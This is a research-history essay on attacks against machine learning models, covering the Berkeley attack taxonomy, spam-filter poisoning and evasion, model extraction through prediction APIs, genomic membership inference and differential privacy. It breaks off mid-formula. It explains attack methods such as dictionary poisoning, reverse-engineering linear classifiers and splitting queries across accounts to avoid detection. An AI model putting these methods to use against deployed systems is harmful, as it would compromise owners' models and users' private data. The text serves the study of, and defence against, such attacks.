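# How model inversion, membership inference and model extraction entered taxonomies of attacks on machine learning

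## The first attack taxonomies: integrity and availability, 2006 to 2010

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. An attacker can add misleading examples to that data, disguise an input so that the model gets it wrong, or study the model's answers to infer information its owner wants to keep private. An attack taxonomy classifies these attacks by properties such as the attacker's goal, access and timing. Designers use it to check which threats they have considered.

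Model inversion, membership inference and model extraction are attacks that work by studying a model's answers. In model inversion, the attacker infers an unknown fact about a person or reconstructs a typical input. In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, and in model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of the model. Researchers published the best-known versions between 2014 and 2017. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the first general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2006. It had no category for any of the three, largely because of the kind of system the group had in mind.

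### How a spam filter learns

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, was one of the group's own targets, and it is simple enough to show the basic terms at work. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, a Berkeley doctoral thesis, sets out its workings in full. Training begins with a collection of old messages, each carrying a label, "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). The program breaks every message into tokens, which are roughly words. The presence or absence of each token is a feature, meaning a measurable property of the input on which the prediction will rest. For each token w the program then computes a raw score:

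P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain w. Suppose the set holds 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the spam messages and 5 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 5,000/5,500, or about 0.91. A smoothing step pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value. The resulting token scores are the model's parameters, which are set during training and then used to make predictions.

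To predict whether a new message is spam, SpamBayes selects at most 150 of its tokens, those with the most extreme scores, and combines those scores with a statistical test into one message score between 0 and 1. With the default settings, a score of up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything between is labeled "unsure". Many classifiers (models that assign inputs to classes) return a confidence value, the probability they assign to a class, with the label or instead of it. The SpamBayes message score serves the same purpose, although it comes from a significance test and is not strictly a probability.

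The filter can pass spam as legitimate mail (a false negative) or treat legitimate mail as spam (a false positive).

How much an attacker can do depends partly on how much he knows. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of the field, describes a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the target: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For SpamBayes, that would include the table of token scores. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can send inputs and observe the resulting labels or confidence values. A spammer, for example, might open an account behind the filter and watch which of his messages reach the inbox. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for, and so has a fair idea of what sort of data it was trained on. They also describe gray-box cases, in which the attacker typically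 knows the features and the type of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters.

### Three axes and eight classes

Computer security already sorted harms by whether they breached confidentiality, integrity or availability, a triad that *Warning Signs* (Hall and Burt, 2019) cites as the standard guide for security work on traditional software. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information in a system. Integrity means that nobody can alter the information or the system without authority, and availability means that the system works when its legitimate users need it. An intruder would breach a mail server's confidentiality by reading the stored mail, its integrity by rewriting that mail, and its availability by knocking the server offline.

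The Berkeley group took two of these three words, integrity and availability. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) used an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and flags break-ins, as its main example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended the scheme and used the spam filter for its worked examples instead. Researchers had been publishing attacks on spam filters since 2004, as Biggio and Roli recount, but the 2006 paper was broader and categorised attacks both on training and on the finished model.

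Both versions place an attack on three axes. Influence concerns what the attacker can touch. A causative attack alters training through control over some of the training data; an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model. The second axis, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted as harmless, from availability attacks, which produce errors or failures that make the system unusable for legitimate users. Specificity runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any of a broad class of inputs will do. Barreno and colleagues describe the axes as spectra, specificity above all, but taking the two ends of each gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. Their spam examples fill the grid like this:

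| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam | Mis-train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train the filter to pass any one of several spams | Mis-train the filter to block legitimate mail broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
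| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

The most common attack on real spam filters is the exploratory integrity attack. A spammer misspells the words that give the message away, or adds words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, so that the message's score drops below the threshold. The spammer finds a message that the filter's token table gets wrong, without changing the table.

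A causative integrity attack takes more patience, because the attacker must first influence the filter's training. In the 2010 paper's example, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the innocent-looking "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only individual words, not their order, can't distinguish the two messages. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the sales pitch will later pass. The spammer must make sure that retraining happens before the campaign starts. A word such as "Viagra", already strongly associated with spam, would be harder to make look legitimate this way.

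The group's experiments concentrated on causative availability attacks. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of common words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and the next retraining raises the spam score of all those words. The filter then starts to mistake ordinary mail, which contains the same words, for spam. Barreno reports that with a list of words from Usenet discussion groups, and control over only 1% of the training messages, the attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Usenet list did more damage than an English dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use. A user whose filter behaves like this will probably switch it off, which may be the spammer's aim.

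The focused attack targets a single expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. Barreno and colleagues tested this on inboxes of about 1,000 training messages, again with 1% under the attacker's control. When the attacker guessed half of the target's tokens correctly, the filter still classified only 5.8% of the target messages as ham and marked 71% as "unsure".

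An attack's specificity made a clear difference to defence. The group tried a method that trains the filter with and without each candidate message and discards any message that noticeably lowers accuracy on a set of test mail. It caught every message from the dictionary attack, but only 7% of those from the focused attack when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when he had guessed them all. The focused attack is aimed at one future email and does little harm to the test messages, so the method misses most of it.

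The exploratory availability category is much weaker than the others. In the example given for it, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam run, and the victim is flooded with bounced messages and angry replies. These replies are not spam, so a filter that delivers them makes no mistake. Barreno and colleagues concede that attacks in this category on the learning component itself are uncommon. They suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it.

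### Narrower meanings for familiar words

Integrity and availability have slightly different meanings on the second axis than in the triad. Barreno and colleagues assume a detector that classifies inputs as harmful or benign. Its integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and its availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation. A false negative breaches integrity by letting an attacker through, while a false positive tends to breach availability by turning away a legitimate user or message. The 2006 version defined availability attacks more loosely, as anything that caused so many errors of both kinds that the system became effectively unusable. The 2010 version describes them as denial of service, "usually via false positives".

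The word "usually" allowed for other kinds of availability attack. The 2010 paper mentions that an attacker could slow down a filter that analyses pictures by sending it many emails with images, because of the computation needed to process them. The definition of integrity had no such flexibility, and two attacks on SpamBayes show how far the term had moved from its meaning in the security triad. The dictionary attack corrupts the filter's token table, which the triad would plainly treat as a breach of the filter's integrity, but the taxonomy classes it as an availability attack because it harms legitimate mail. Padding a spam message with innocent words changes nothing inside the filter, yet the taxonomy counts it as an integrity attack. This usage makes sense if "integrity" refers to the inbox behind the filter, but less sense for a model that isn't protecting anything.

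It also requires exactly two classes, one of them harmful. A model that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has no false negatives in this sense. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis of errors did not extend easily beyond two classes and left the problem to future work. Later taxonomies widened the integrity category to cover any output the attacker chooses.

### Why confidentiality was missing

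The formal part of the 2010 paper shows most clearly why the taxonomy had no third violation. Barreno and colleagues model an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, the attacker chooses how to generate the inputs (and, in a causative attack, how to influence the training data), and the players then settle up according to a total cost:

Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The sum runs over the inputs on which the model makes predictions. For each one, C assigns a cost that depends only on the input x, the model's label f(x) and the true label y. If an attacker worked out a spam filter's entire token table, or learned from it whom the owner corresponds with, but did nothing further, no message would be mislabeled as a result, and the sum would contain no term for what the attacker had learned. In this game, a disclosure adds to the defender's cost only if the attacker later uses it to cause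 an error.

Secrets come up often in the taxonomy papers, but nearly always as a means of evading the classifier. The 2010 paper lets the attacker use the classifier as an "oracle" by sending it inputs of his choice and reading the labels, which it calls probing. It classes earlier work on reverse engineering a classifier as an exploratory integrity attack, because the purpose was to find an input close to the one the attacker wanted to send that the classifier would wrongly accept. Barreno and colleagues suggest making evasion harder by hiding the training data, adding randomness to the answers, or cutting off feedback such as bounced emails. In 2006 they had doubted how much a defender gains by keeping the training set secret, because an attacker usually knows something about the problem already. That doubt is reasonable if secrecy is only meant to prevent evasion, but it does little to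 address the privacy of the people whose mail is in the training set.

The Berkeley group's 2006 paper also notes that an adversary who knows the decision boundary, the line between the inputs a model accepts and those it rejects, might be able to infer confidential information about the training data. It describes exploratory attacks as attempts "to discover information", a definition broad enough to include attackers who want only information. By 2010 the group had narrowed the definition to attacks that exploit misclassifications without affecting training. Biggio and Roli report that researchers now more commonly use "poisoning" for "causative" and "evasion" for "exploratory", though "evasion" is narrower than even the 2010 definition of "exploratory".

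Barreno's thesis comes closest to treating disclosure as a harm in its own right. He imagines, under the heading "Secrecy as a primary concern", a hospital whose spam filter has trained on the emails of its medical staff. The filter's internal state may then contain sensitive medical information, which an attacker may want for its own sake. Barreno notes that secrecy could therefore matter for personal information security, business secrecy or regulatory compliance, as well as for resistance to attack. He lists this among the open problems and gives no method for extracting the information.

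Barreno and colleagues return to the point at the end of the 2010 paper, where they call measuring leaked information one of the most promising directions for research. They remark that counting bits would not be enough, since leaking a nine-digit social security number does far more damage than leaking a nine-digit postal code. They offered no way to measure that difference, and the grid kept its eight classes until 2011, when Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

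## Privacy becomes a category before the main attacks, 2005 to 2013

When Huang and colleagues added privacy to the Berkeley taxonomy in 2011, forerunners of model extraction and membership inference had already been published. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had shown how to recover a classifier's weights by querying it, which was treated as a way of evading spam filters. A team of geneticists had shown how to detect one person's data in published averages, but their work had nothing to do with machine learning, and Huang and colleagues do not cite it.

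### Reverse-engineering a filter to evade it

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how a spammer could beat a filter without knowing how it works. Earlier research had given the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, which they considered unrealistic. Their spammer has only query access: he sends messages to a test account behind the filter and sees which ones it blocks. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. He also has an ideal message, the best possible sales pitch, and every departure from it makes the pitch weaker. A cost function measures the loss:

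a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message the spammer sends, xᵢ* is its value in his ideal message, and aᵢ is how much changing that feature by one unit hurts him. Removing the product's name, for example, would probably hurt him more than removing most other words. He wants to find the message that the filter accepts and whose changes hurt him least, without the number of queries growing too fast as the number of features increases. Lowd and Meek state that his goal is "not to perfectly model the classifier".

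For linear classifiers, their method produces a nearly perfect copy anyway. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the input if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous numbers, the attacker can take the blocked input and change its features one at a time to match the accepted input until the verdict flips. The last feature he changed must have a nonzero weight. He adjusts this feature by repeated halving until the input lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, and then moves it one unit further into the accepted region. He then finds how far each of the other features must move to flip the verdict back. If one of them has to move four units to undo the one-unit step, its weight is a quarter of the first feature's weight.

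The attacker learns every weight, to any accuracy he chooses, up to a common positive factor. This factor doesn't matter, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by it leaves every decision unchanged. He then compares each weight with the penalty for changing that feature, and changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of penalty.

Spam filters usually record words as present or absent, and with such features, copying a filter is much harder than evading it. Lowd and Meek prove that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Yet if every word change counts equally, the spammer can find an accepted message that differs from his ideal pitch by at most twice the minimum number of words. He starts from a legitimate message and undoes its differences from the pitch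 one by one, keeping each reversal if the message still passes the filter. When no single reversal works, he tries to replace two differences with one new one, and he stops when that fails too.

Lowd and Meek tested the attack on two linear filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. They limited the attacker to words he could easily guess. With a list of the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, the median attack changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries on one filter, and changed 12 words and took about 10,000 queries on the other. Over half the time, the attack changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the verdict, which were 16.3% of runs on one filter and 27.6% on the other. Tens of thousands of test emails is a lot for a real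 spammer, but Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and expected that others could reduce the number considerably.

Huang and colleagues kept this work under exploratory integrity attacks, where the Berkeley group had already placed it, and added that the group had since found evasion easier than reverse engineering. For a broad family of classifiers, an attacker can search directly for an input that gets through with little modification, without estimating the whole boundary, so a spammer does not need a complete copy of the filter. In the Berkeley dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) accordingly titled the part on queries "Partial Reverse-Engineering of Classifiers through Near-Optimal Evasion".

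That classification fits the spammer's purpose, but it has no category for an attacker who wants the weights themselves. Lowd and Meek came close to such a case at the end of their paper, where they asked when an adversary could reverse-engineer functions that predict numbers, "such as car insurance rates". A rival insurer might want the formula even with no plan to evade it.

### Finding one person in a DNA mixture

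*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) presents a forensic test for whether a particular person left DNA on a surface that many people had touched. The test uses SNPs (single nucleotide polymorphisms), positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. A typical SNP has two variants, A and B. Each person carries two copies of each SNP, so the share of A in one person is 0, 0.5 or 1.

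Call that share Y at a given SNP. The test compares it with the frequency of A in the mixture, M, and its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry, Pop:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Suppose that A has a frequency of 0.30 in the population and 0.32 in the mixture. Someone with two copies of A scores 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02, and someone with none scores 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02. One such score is worthless as evidence, since chance alone makes frequencies differ a little. But a contributor's own DNA pulls the mixture slightly towards him across the genome, and the test combines these small pulls over all s SNPs:

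T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

SD(D) is the standard deviation of the scores. For a person who is not in the mixture, T should be close to zero. T grows with √s, so using more SNPs makes a small average D easier to detect. If D averages 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 100 SNPs give T = 0.2, which is indistinguishable from chance, while 500,000 SNPs give T ≈ 14.

In simulations with the genetic data of 1,423 people, Homer and colleagues found that 10,000 to 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect someone who supplied between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. They also mixed real DNA from known donors and measured it on commercial genotyping chips. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, the test identified every contributor and flagged nobody else. In the two-person mixtures, it also flagged relatives of the contributors. The method requires a detailed genetic profile of the person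 being tested for, and the reference population must match the mixture's ancestry.

The finding mattered beyond forensics because the test needs only the mixture's frequencies, and medical researchers routinely published such frequencies. A genome-wide association study looks for variants linked to a disease by comparing patients with healthy controls. Many of these studies released only group averages, partly to hide the individuals, but Homer and colleagues warned that averages do not hide them fully. If the test places someone in the patient group, it also reveals that the person has the disease.

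The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed the aggregate files from the public part of its databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published, according to an NIH fact sheet (2008). Researchers could still apply for the data if they agreed to the confidentiality rules that already covered individual records. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew their aggregate data. A separate NIH policy statement (2008) extended the new rule to approved studies that NIH had not yet posted and to all future ones.

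Opinions differed on whether the risk justified the restriction. NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used the method on its data, and pointed out that few people outside research could obtain the necessary genetic profile. The Scientist, in *NIH reins in genome access*, quoted the paper's senior author, David Craig, as saying that the threat "really sounds kind of farfetched", although he had helped NIH to assess it. Open Access News (2008) passed on a Nature News report that scientists in the field considered the removals premature and feared for their research. But many patients had taken part on the promise that their information would stay private. The Los Angeles Times, in *DNA profiles blocked from public access*, reported that 140 individuals or institutions had already downloaded the data, and that NIH had no way to retrieve the copies. Data that might prove sensitive is hard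 to protect after release, which is a reason to act early. The restriction was still under discussion in late 2017, when NIH received public comments on a proposal to change how it managed such summary results (NIH, 2022).

A genetic database keeps working normally when someone runs this test. In the Berkeley group's game, the defender loses only when labels are wrong, so the disclosure would not have counted as a loss.

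### Privacy joins the taxonomy

Three of the five people who wrote the 2011 paper had also worked on the 2006 taxonomy, and the paper keeps the taxonomy's other two axes. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains information from the learning system, "compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users". With a spam filter, the attacker would use its responses to infer confidential information from the mail it was trained on.

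Barreno and colleagues had already described exploratory attackers as gathering information in 2006. The 2010 definition dropped that wording, but Huang and colleagues restored it in 2011 and specified the information: exploratory attackers use techniques such as probing the detector "to discover information about it or its training data". In both 2006 and 2011, this wording belongs to the influence axis, which describes how an attack proceeds. Under the 2006 taxonomy, someone who probed a filter only to learn about its training mail would have counted as an exploratory attacker, but neither integrity nor availability described the harm he had done. The 2011 paper added privacy as a category for that harm.

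Privacy fits loosely into the rest of the scheme. Huang and colleagues call it "qualitatively different" from the other violations and discuss it in a separate section. Their formal game still ends by comparing the model's predictions with the true labels. They also say the violation and specificity axes determine which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, though a privacy attacker may not want any misclassified. The distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks could apply to privacy, since an attacker could seek one particular patient's record or any patient's, but the paper discusses that distinction only in terms of errors.

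The influence axis, which separates exploratory from causative attacks, is easier to apply to privacy. An exploratory attacker probes a released statistic or model for information about the training data. A causative attacker controls some of the training examples and tries to use them to make the system reveal information about the others.

Both are after people's data, not the model itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and advise designers to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm. This is sound advice about defence, but it treats secrecy only as a poor way to protect the system. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has another reason to keep it secret, because a competitor could copy and sell it. Under the 2011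 definitions, that competitor would be an exploratory attacker but would commit none of the three violations, unless the copy also exposed information about the system's users.

### Differential privacy and a brute-force attack

Most of the section on privacy deals with a defence called differential privacy, which Dwork had introduced in 2006. It applies to any randomised procedure M that takes a database and releases an answer. The answer could be a simple average or the full set of weights of a trained classifier. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one row. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D₁ and D₂ and every possible answer t:

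log( Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ) ≤ ε

The probabilities come from the randomness in M, while the databases are fixed. With ε = 0.1, no answer can be more than about 10.5% more likely on one database than on its neighbour, since e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns little about any single row, whatever else they know.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise to the true answer. Suppose a hospital has a database of 100 patients, with a 1 for those who have a certain disease and a 0 for those who do not, and releases the average. Changing one row can move the average by at most 0.01. Noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak, satisfies the definition if its scale is 0.01/ε, which is 0.1 when ε = 0.1. With 10,000 patients, the scale needed for the same ε falls to 0.001. Larger databases can offer the same privacy with much less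 distortion because each row has less influence on the average.

To show how strong the guarantee is, Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows both how the mechanism works and every row of the database except the last. For each possible value of the missing row, the attacker builds a complete candidate database and simulates the mechanism on it to obtain the distribution of its answers. He then queries the real mechanism several times to estimate the distribution of its answers, and chooses the candidate whose simulated distribution is closest.

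Suppose that 30 of the 99 patients he knows about have the disease. The true average is 0.30 if the last patient is healthy and 0.31 if not, so without noise a single query reveals whether that patient has the disease. With Laplace noise of scale 0.1, individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.14, fourteen times the gap between the two cases. Even if he averaged 200 answers, each with fresh noise, the typical error would still be 0.01, as large as the gap.

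Huang and colleagues conclude that, for small enough ε, the attack fails with high probability as long as the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rows. The limit on queries is needed because an attacker with enough answers could average out the noise. Huang and colleagues also claim that the attacker "cannot learn any additional information" about the missing row, which overstates the guarantee because each answer can still shift the odds between two candidates by a factor of up to e^ε. According to the paper, the protection also holds in the causative version, in which the attacker chooses the other n − 1 rows.

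This brute-force attack is a thought experiment that illustrates a defence. Huang and colleagues report measured results for their attacks on SpamBayes and on a network anomaly detector, but demonstrate no privacy attack on a deployed model. Their closest example of a successful one is a 2003 theorem by Dinur and Nissim about a database of n bits that answers questions about the sums of chosen subsets. If the noise in the answers grows more slowly than √n, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire database. The theorem gives a strong reason to add enough noise, but it concerns databases and gives no method for attacking a classifier.

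Much of the remaining discussion covers ways to make learning algorithms private and how much they reduce accuracy. One method trains a classifier as usual and adds noise to its finished weights. Another adds a random term to the objective that training minimises. The 2011 category therefore included a precise definition of protection and several methods for achieving it, but little evidence of what an attacker could extract from an ordinary model.

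### Inferring a property of a whole training set

In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), Ateniese, Felici and colleagues used ordinary models to infer properties of the training set as a whole, such as whether a speech recogniser had learned only from speakers with a certain accent. Differential privacy was never meant to protect this kind of information. Researchers now call the attack property inference.

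The attacker first assembles many training sets, some with the property and some without it, and trains a classifier on each using the same algorithm as the target. He then extracts each classifier's parameters, labels them by whether its training data had the property, and trains a meta-classifier on them. Given the target's parameters, the meta-classifier predicts whether the target's training set had the property. The initial classifiers play much the same role as the shadow models in later membership inference attacks.

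The method requires white-box access. Ateniese and colleagues considered this realistic because vendors at the time often shipped the classifier inside their software, where a determined customer could extract it. They had no legal permission to test commercial products, so they worked with open-source tools of the same type.

In the first experiment, Ateniese and colleagues used 11,137 voice recordings to train speech models and tried to tell which models had learned only from speakers of Indian English. Accent was not an input, but it affected the numbers that described each phoneme (a basic unit of sound). The meta-classifier labeled 922 of 1,016 test cases correctly, or about 91%. When they kept only the five phonemes that differed most between accents, it labeled 306 of 314 correctly, or about 97%. In the second experiment, they trained 70 versions of a classifier that separated web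 traffic from another common type of internet traffic, half with web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half with no traffic to it. The meta-classifier labeled about 96% of the test cases correctly.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because they count correct judgments about single phonemes or single data points stored in a classifier, not about whole models. For the traffic experiment, Ateniese and colleagues do not say whether they kept data points from the same classifier together when they split the data for training and testing. If they did not, the result overstates the attack's accuracy. They also acknowledge that their training sets were strongly biased and that classifiers trained on them would probably perform too poorly for a commercial product. The experiments show that parameters can reveal properties of a training set, but not how well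 the attack would work against a product trained on more varied data.

Ateniese and colleagues also tested a differentially private version of a clustering algorithm, which sorts data into groups and stores the centre of each. They trained it on 70 sets of traffic, and the positions of the centres still clearly showed whether Google traffic had been present. This is partly because differential privacy limits the effect of changing one row, while a training set with Google traffic differs from one without it in thousands of rows. If two databases differ in k rows, the ratio between the probabilities of an answer can be as large as e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and only 100 different rows, that is about 22,000. Differential privacy is designed to let facts about the whole population through, since otherwise the released statistics would be useless.

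The attack's stated purpose was commercial. Ateniese and colleagues write that they are "not interested in privacy leaks" but in what makes one classifier better than another. A vendor could use the method to learn how a competitor had chosen its training data, and they argue that companies should guard their training sets as trade secrets. The attack is exploratory on the Berkeley axes, but it causes no errors, and the vendor whose training methods leak is hardly one of the "system's users" whose privacy the 2011 definition protects.

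## Prediction services turn queries into a kind of attacker access, 2010 to 2016

Ateniese and colleagues could assume white-box access in 2013 because vendors often shipped the classifier inside their software. By then, several companies had begun to sell predictions from models that stayed on the provider's servers and that customers could reach only over the internet. Customers could not inspect these models, but they could send them as many inputs as they were willing to pay for.

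### Upload, train, query

This business is usually called machine learning as a service. A customer, such as a bank, uploads a data set, such as a table of past loans that records which borrowers defaulted. The provider trains a model on the data and makes the model available through a prediction API, a programming interface that takes an input and returns the model's prediction. The bank's website can then send a new applicant's details and receive "will repay", usually with a confidence value. The bank needs no servers of its own and little knowledge of machine learning.

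Agarwal and Breckenridge (2010) announced Google's Prediction API in *BigQuery and Prediction API* on 19 May 2010, as a free preview for a limited number of developers. By September some of them were using it to identify spam, according to Google's *Prediction API* (2010), so a spam filter, the Berkeley group's standard example, could now be queried through an API. Google opened the service to all developers in May 2011. In *Google Prediction API helps all apps to adapt and learn*, Green (2011) also promised a gallery where users could sell access to their models, such as one that judged the mood of social media posts. In another post, Green presented machine learning with the service as three API calls; Google's software chose the training algorithm.

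BigML, a start-up founded in Oregon in 2011, released its API in March 2012, according to its own timeline. It stopped requiring invitations on 23 October 2012, as josverwoerd (2012) announced on the company blog in *Open for Business*. Two days later, another post by josverwoerd (2012) introduced the BigML Gallery, where the owner of a model could give it away, sell it at any price, or keep it and let other people make predictions with it. The last option let strangers query a model that its owner wanted to keep secret.

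The two largest cloud companies launched their services later. Microsoft (2014) announced Azure Machine Learning on 16 June 2014, and customers could use it from 14 July, according to RedMonk's *Microsoft goes after the barrier to entry for data science* (2014). Amazon Machine Learning followed in April 2015. *Expanding the Cloud* (2015), a post on Amazon's technology blog All Things Distributed, listed fraud detection first among the service's uses, so some of the models would be used on people with a reason to evade them.

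Google shut down its service on 30 April 2018, according to a notice attached to one of its software libraries, and referred users to a successor, Cloud Machine Learning Engine. BigML said it had 200,000 users in June 2024, and its blog was still publishing Oscar predictions in 2026.

### What the services allowed

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compares the four services and PredictionIO, an open-source framework, as they stood early that year. It calls a model white-box if users may download it for local use, and black-box if they can only query it.

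| | Download the model | Charge others for queries | Confidence values | Price per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | Yes | Yes | $0.50 or more |
| BigML | Yes | Yes | Yes | From $0.10 to $5, depending on subscription |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | – |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | $0.10 |
| PredictionIO | Yes | No | No | – |

The BigML figures are minimum prices, since model owners set their own fees. Owners could also offer a model for queries only.

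Google, Microsoft and Amazon did not let even the customer who had supplied the training data download the resulting model. Google also did not specify which training algorithm it used, and Amazon documented only part of how it prepared the data. BigML gave the range, average and standard deviation of every feature in the training set. All the services listed the features that a model expected and their types, because customers needed this information to write valid queries.

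### From test emails to an API

Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed about 25,000 real emails to get around one of the two filters. At Amazon's 2016 price, that many predictions would have cost $2.50. Tramèr and colleagues measured a delay of roughly a tenth of a second per query on Amazon, so they would have taken about 42 minutes to run. Nobody sold predictions from Hotmail's filter at that price, but a company that built its fraud detector on a service like Amazon's exposed it to this kind of probing if outsiders could reach the API.

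Attackers also no longer had to disguise their probes, because a prediction API accepts inputs that the customer chooses, including ones that describe no real person or message. Tramèr and colleagues ran their attacks against models in their own accounts. They stress that the attacks used only the interfaces the services offered and did not try to bypass any login or access control.

Prediction services also gave attackers more information per query than spam filters did. A spammer who checks an inbox learns only whether a message got through, which is at most one bit. BigML returned confidence values with five decimal places, enough to distinguish about 100,000 answers, or almost 17 bits. Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Honest customers rarely need such precision, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it made models much easier to copy.

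### The variables of query access

Query access can be worth a lot or very little to an attacker, depending on the interface.

How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the model returns. A label shows only which side of a decision boundary an input lies on, so Lowd and Meek's method has to search for the boundary before it can measure anything. In many types of model, a confidence value changes whenever the input does. If an attacker raises an applicant's income by $1,000 and the probability of default falls from 0.31 to 0.29, he has measured the effect of income in two queries, even though the label was "will repay" both times. For small neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues needed 5,410 queries on average to make a nearly perfect copy from confidence values, and 108,200 to make a slightly worse one from labels alone.

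Some services also answered incomplete queries, in which the sender leaves features blank. This is convenient for a bank that doesn't know an applicant's age, but it lets an attacker examine features one at a time. BigML, for example, offered decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input, such as whether income exceeds $40,000. Each result determines the next test. If the feature being tested was blank, BigML stopped there and returned the prediction stored at that point, along with the feature's name. An attacker could send an entirely blank query to find out which feature the tree tested first, fill in that feature, and continue down the tree. For one tree that sorted tax records, this reduced the queries needed to copy it from 101,057 to 29,609.

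An attacker can query a model directly, by setting its features, or indirectly, by sending a raw input that the service converts into features (feature extraction). By default, Amazon divided each numeric input into bins that held equal shares of the training data. If the cutoffs for age were 25, 40 and 60, an age of 37 became the four features 0, 1, 0, 0, and an age of 45 became 0, 0, 1, 0. No age produces the midpoint, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Lowd and Meek's search for the decision boundary needs such in-between values, so it fails here.

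Tramèr and colleagues got around the binning by varying a number until the model's output changed, which showed that the number had crossed into the next bin. In the example, the boundaries themselves would reveal that a quarter of the people in the training data were under 25.

An adaptive attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, while a non-adaptive attacker fixes all the queries in advance and can submit them as a batch. To locate a threshold between 0 and 100 to within 0.001, an adaptive attacker halves the interval 17 times. A non-adaptive attacker would need about 100,000 evenly spaced queries to get the same precision from labels. But the adaptive attacker has to wait for every answer, about half a second each on BigML. All the services reviewed accepted batches, although Amazon's took so long to process that Tramèr and colleagues sent even their non-adaptive queries one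 by one.

Finally, providers can set query quotas, raise fees or watch for suspicious traffic. These measures may make an attack that needs a million queries impractical but still allow one that needs a thousand. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that detection is hard if several colluding users split the queries among their accounts. Their own attack uses only the labels that the interface returns, and it needs few of them.

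### Training a substitute to fool the original

Papernot and colleagues wanted to make a remote model misclassify its inputs. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that a person would barely notice or would ignore, but that lead a model to the wrong answer. In one of their illustrations, a model takes a stop sign for a yield sign. The usual ways of making such examples required the model's parameters, which the attacker used to calculate whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the model's error. He can't calculate this from a label alone.

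Their solution was to train a second model, the substitute, on the remote model's outputs. The attacker knows everything about the substitute because he built it. He makes adversarial examples against it and sends them to the remote model, hoping that the two models have similar decision boundaries.

He begins with a small set of inputs of the right kind. For a model that reads handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues used either 150 standard test images or 100 digits that they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. The attacker asks the remote model to label these, trains a first substitute on the labels, and then generates a new image from each old one:

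x′ = x + λ · sgn(J(x))

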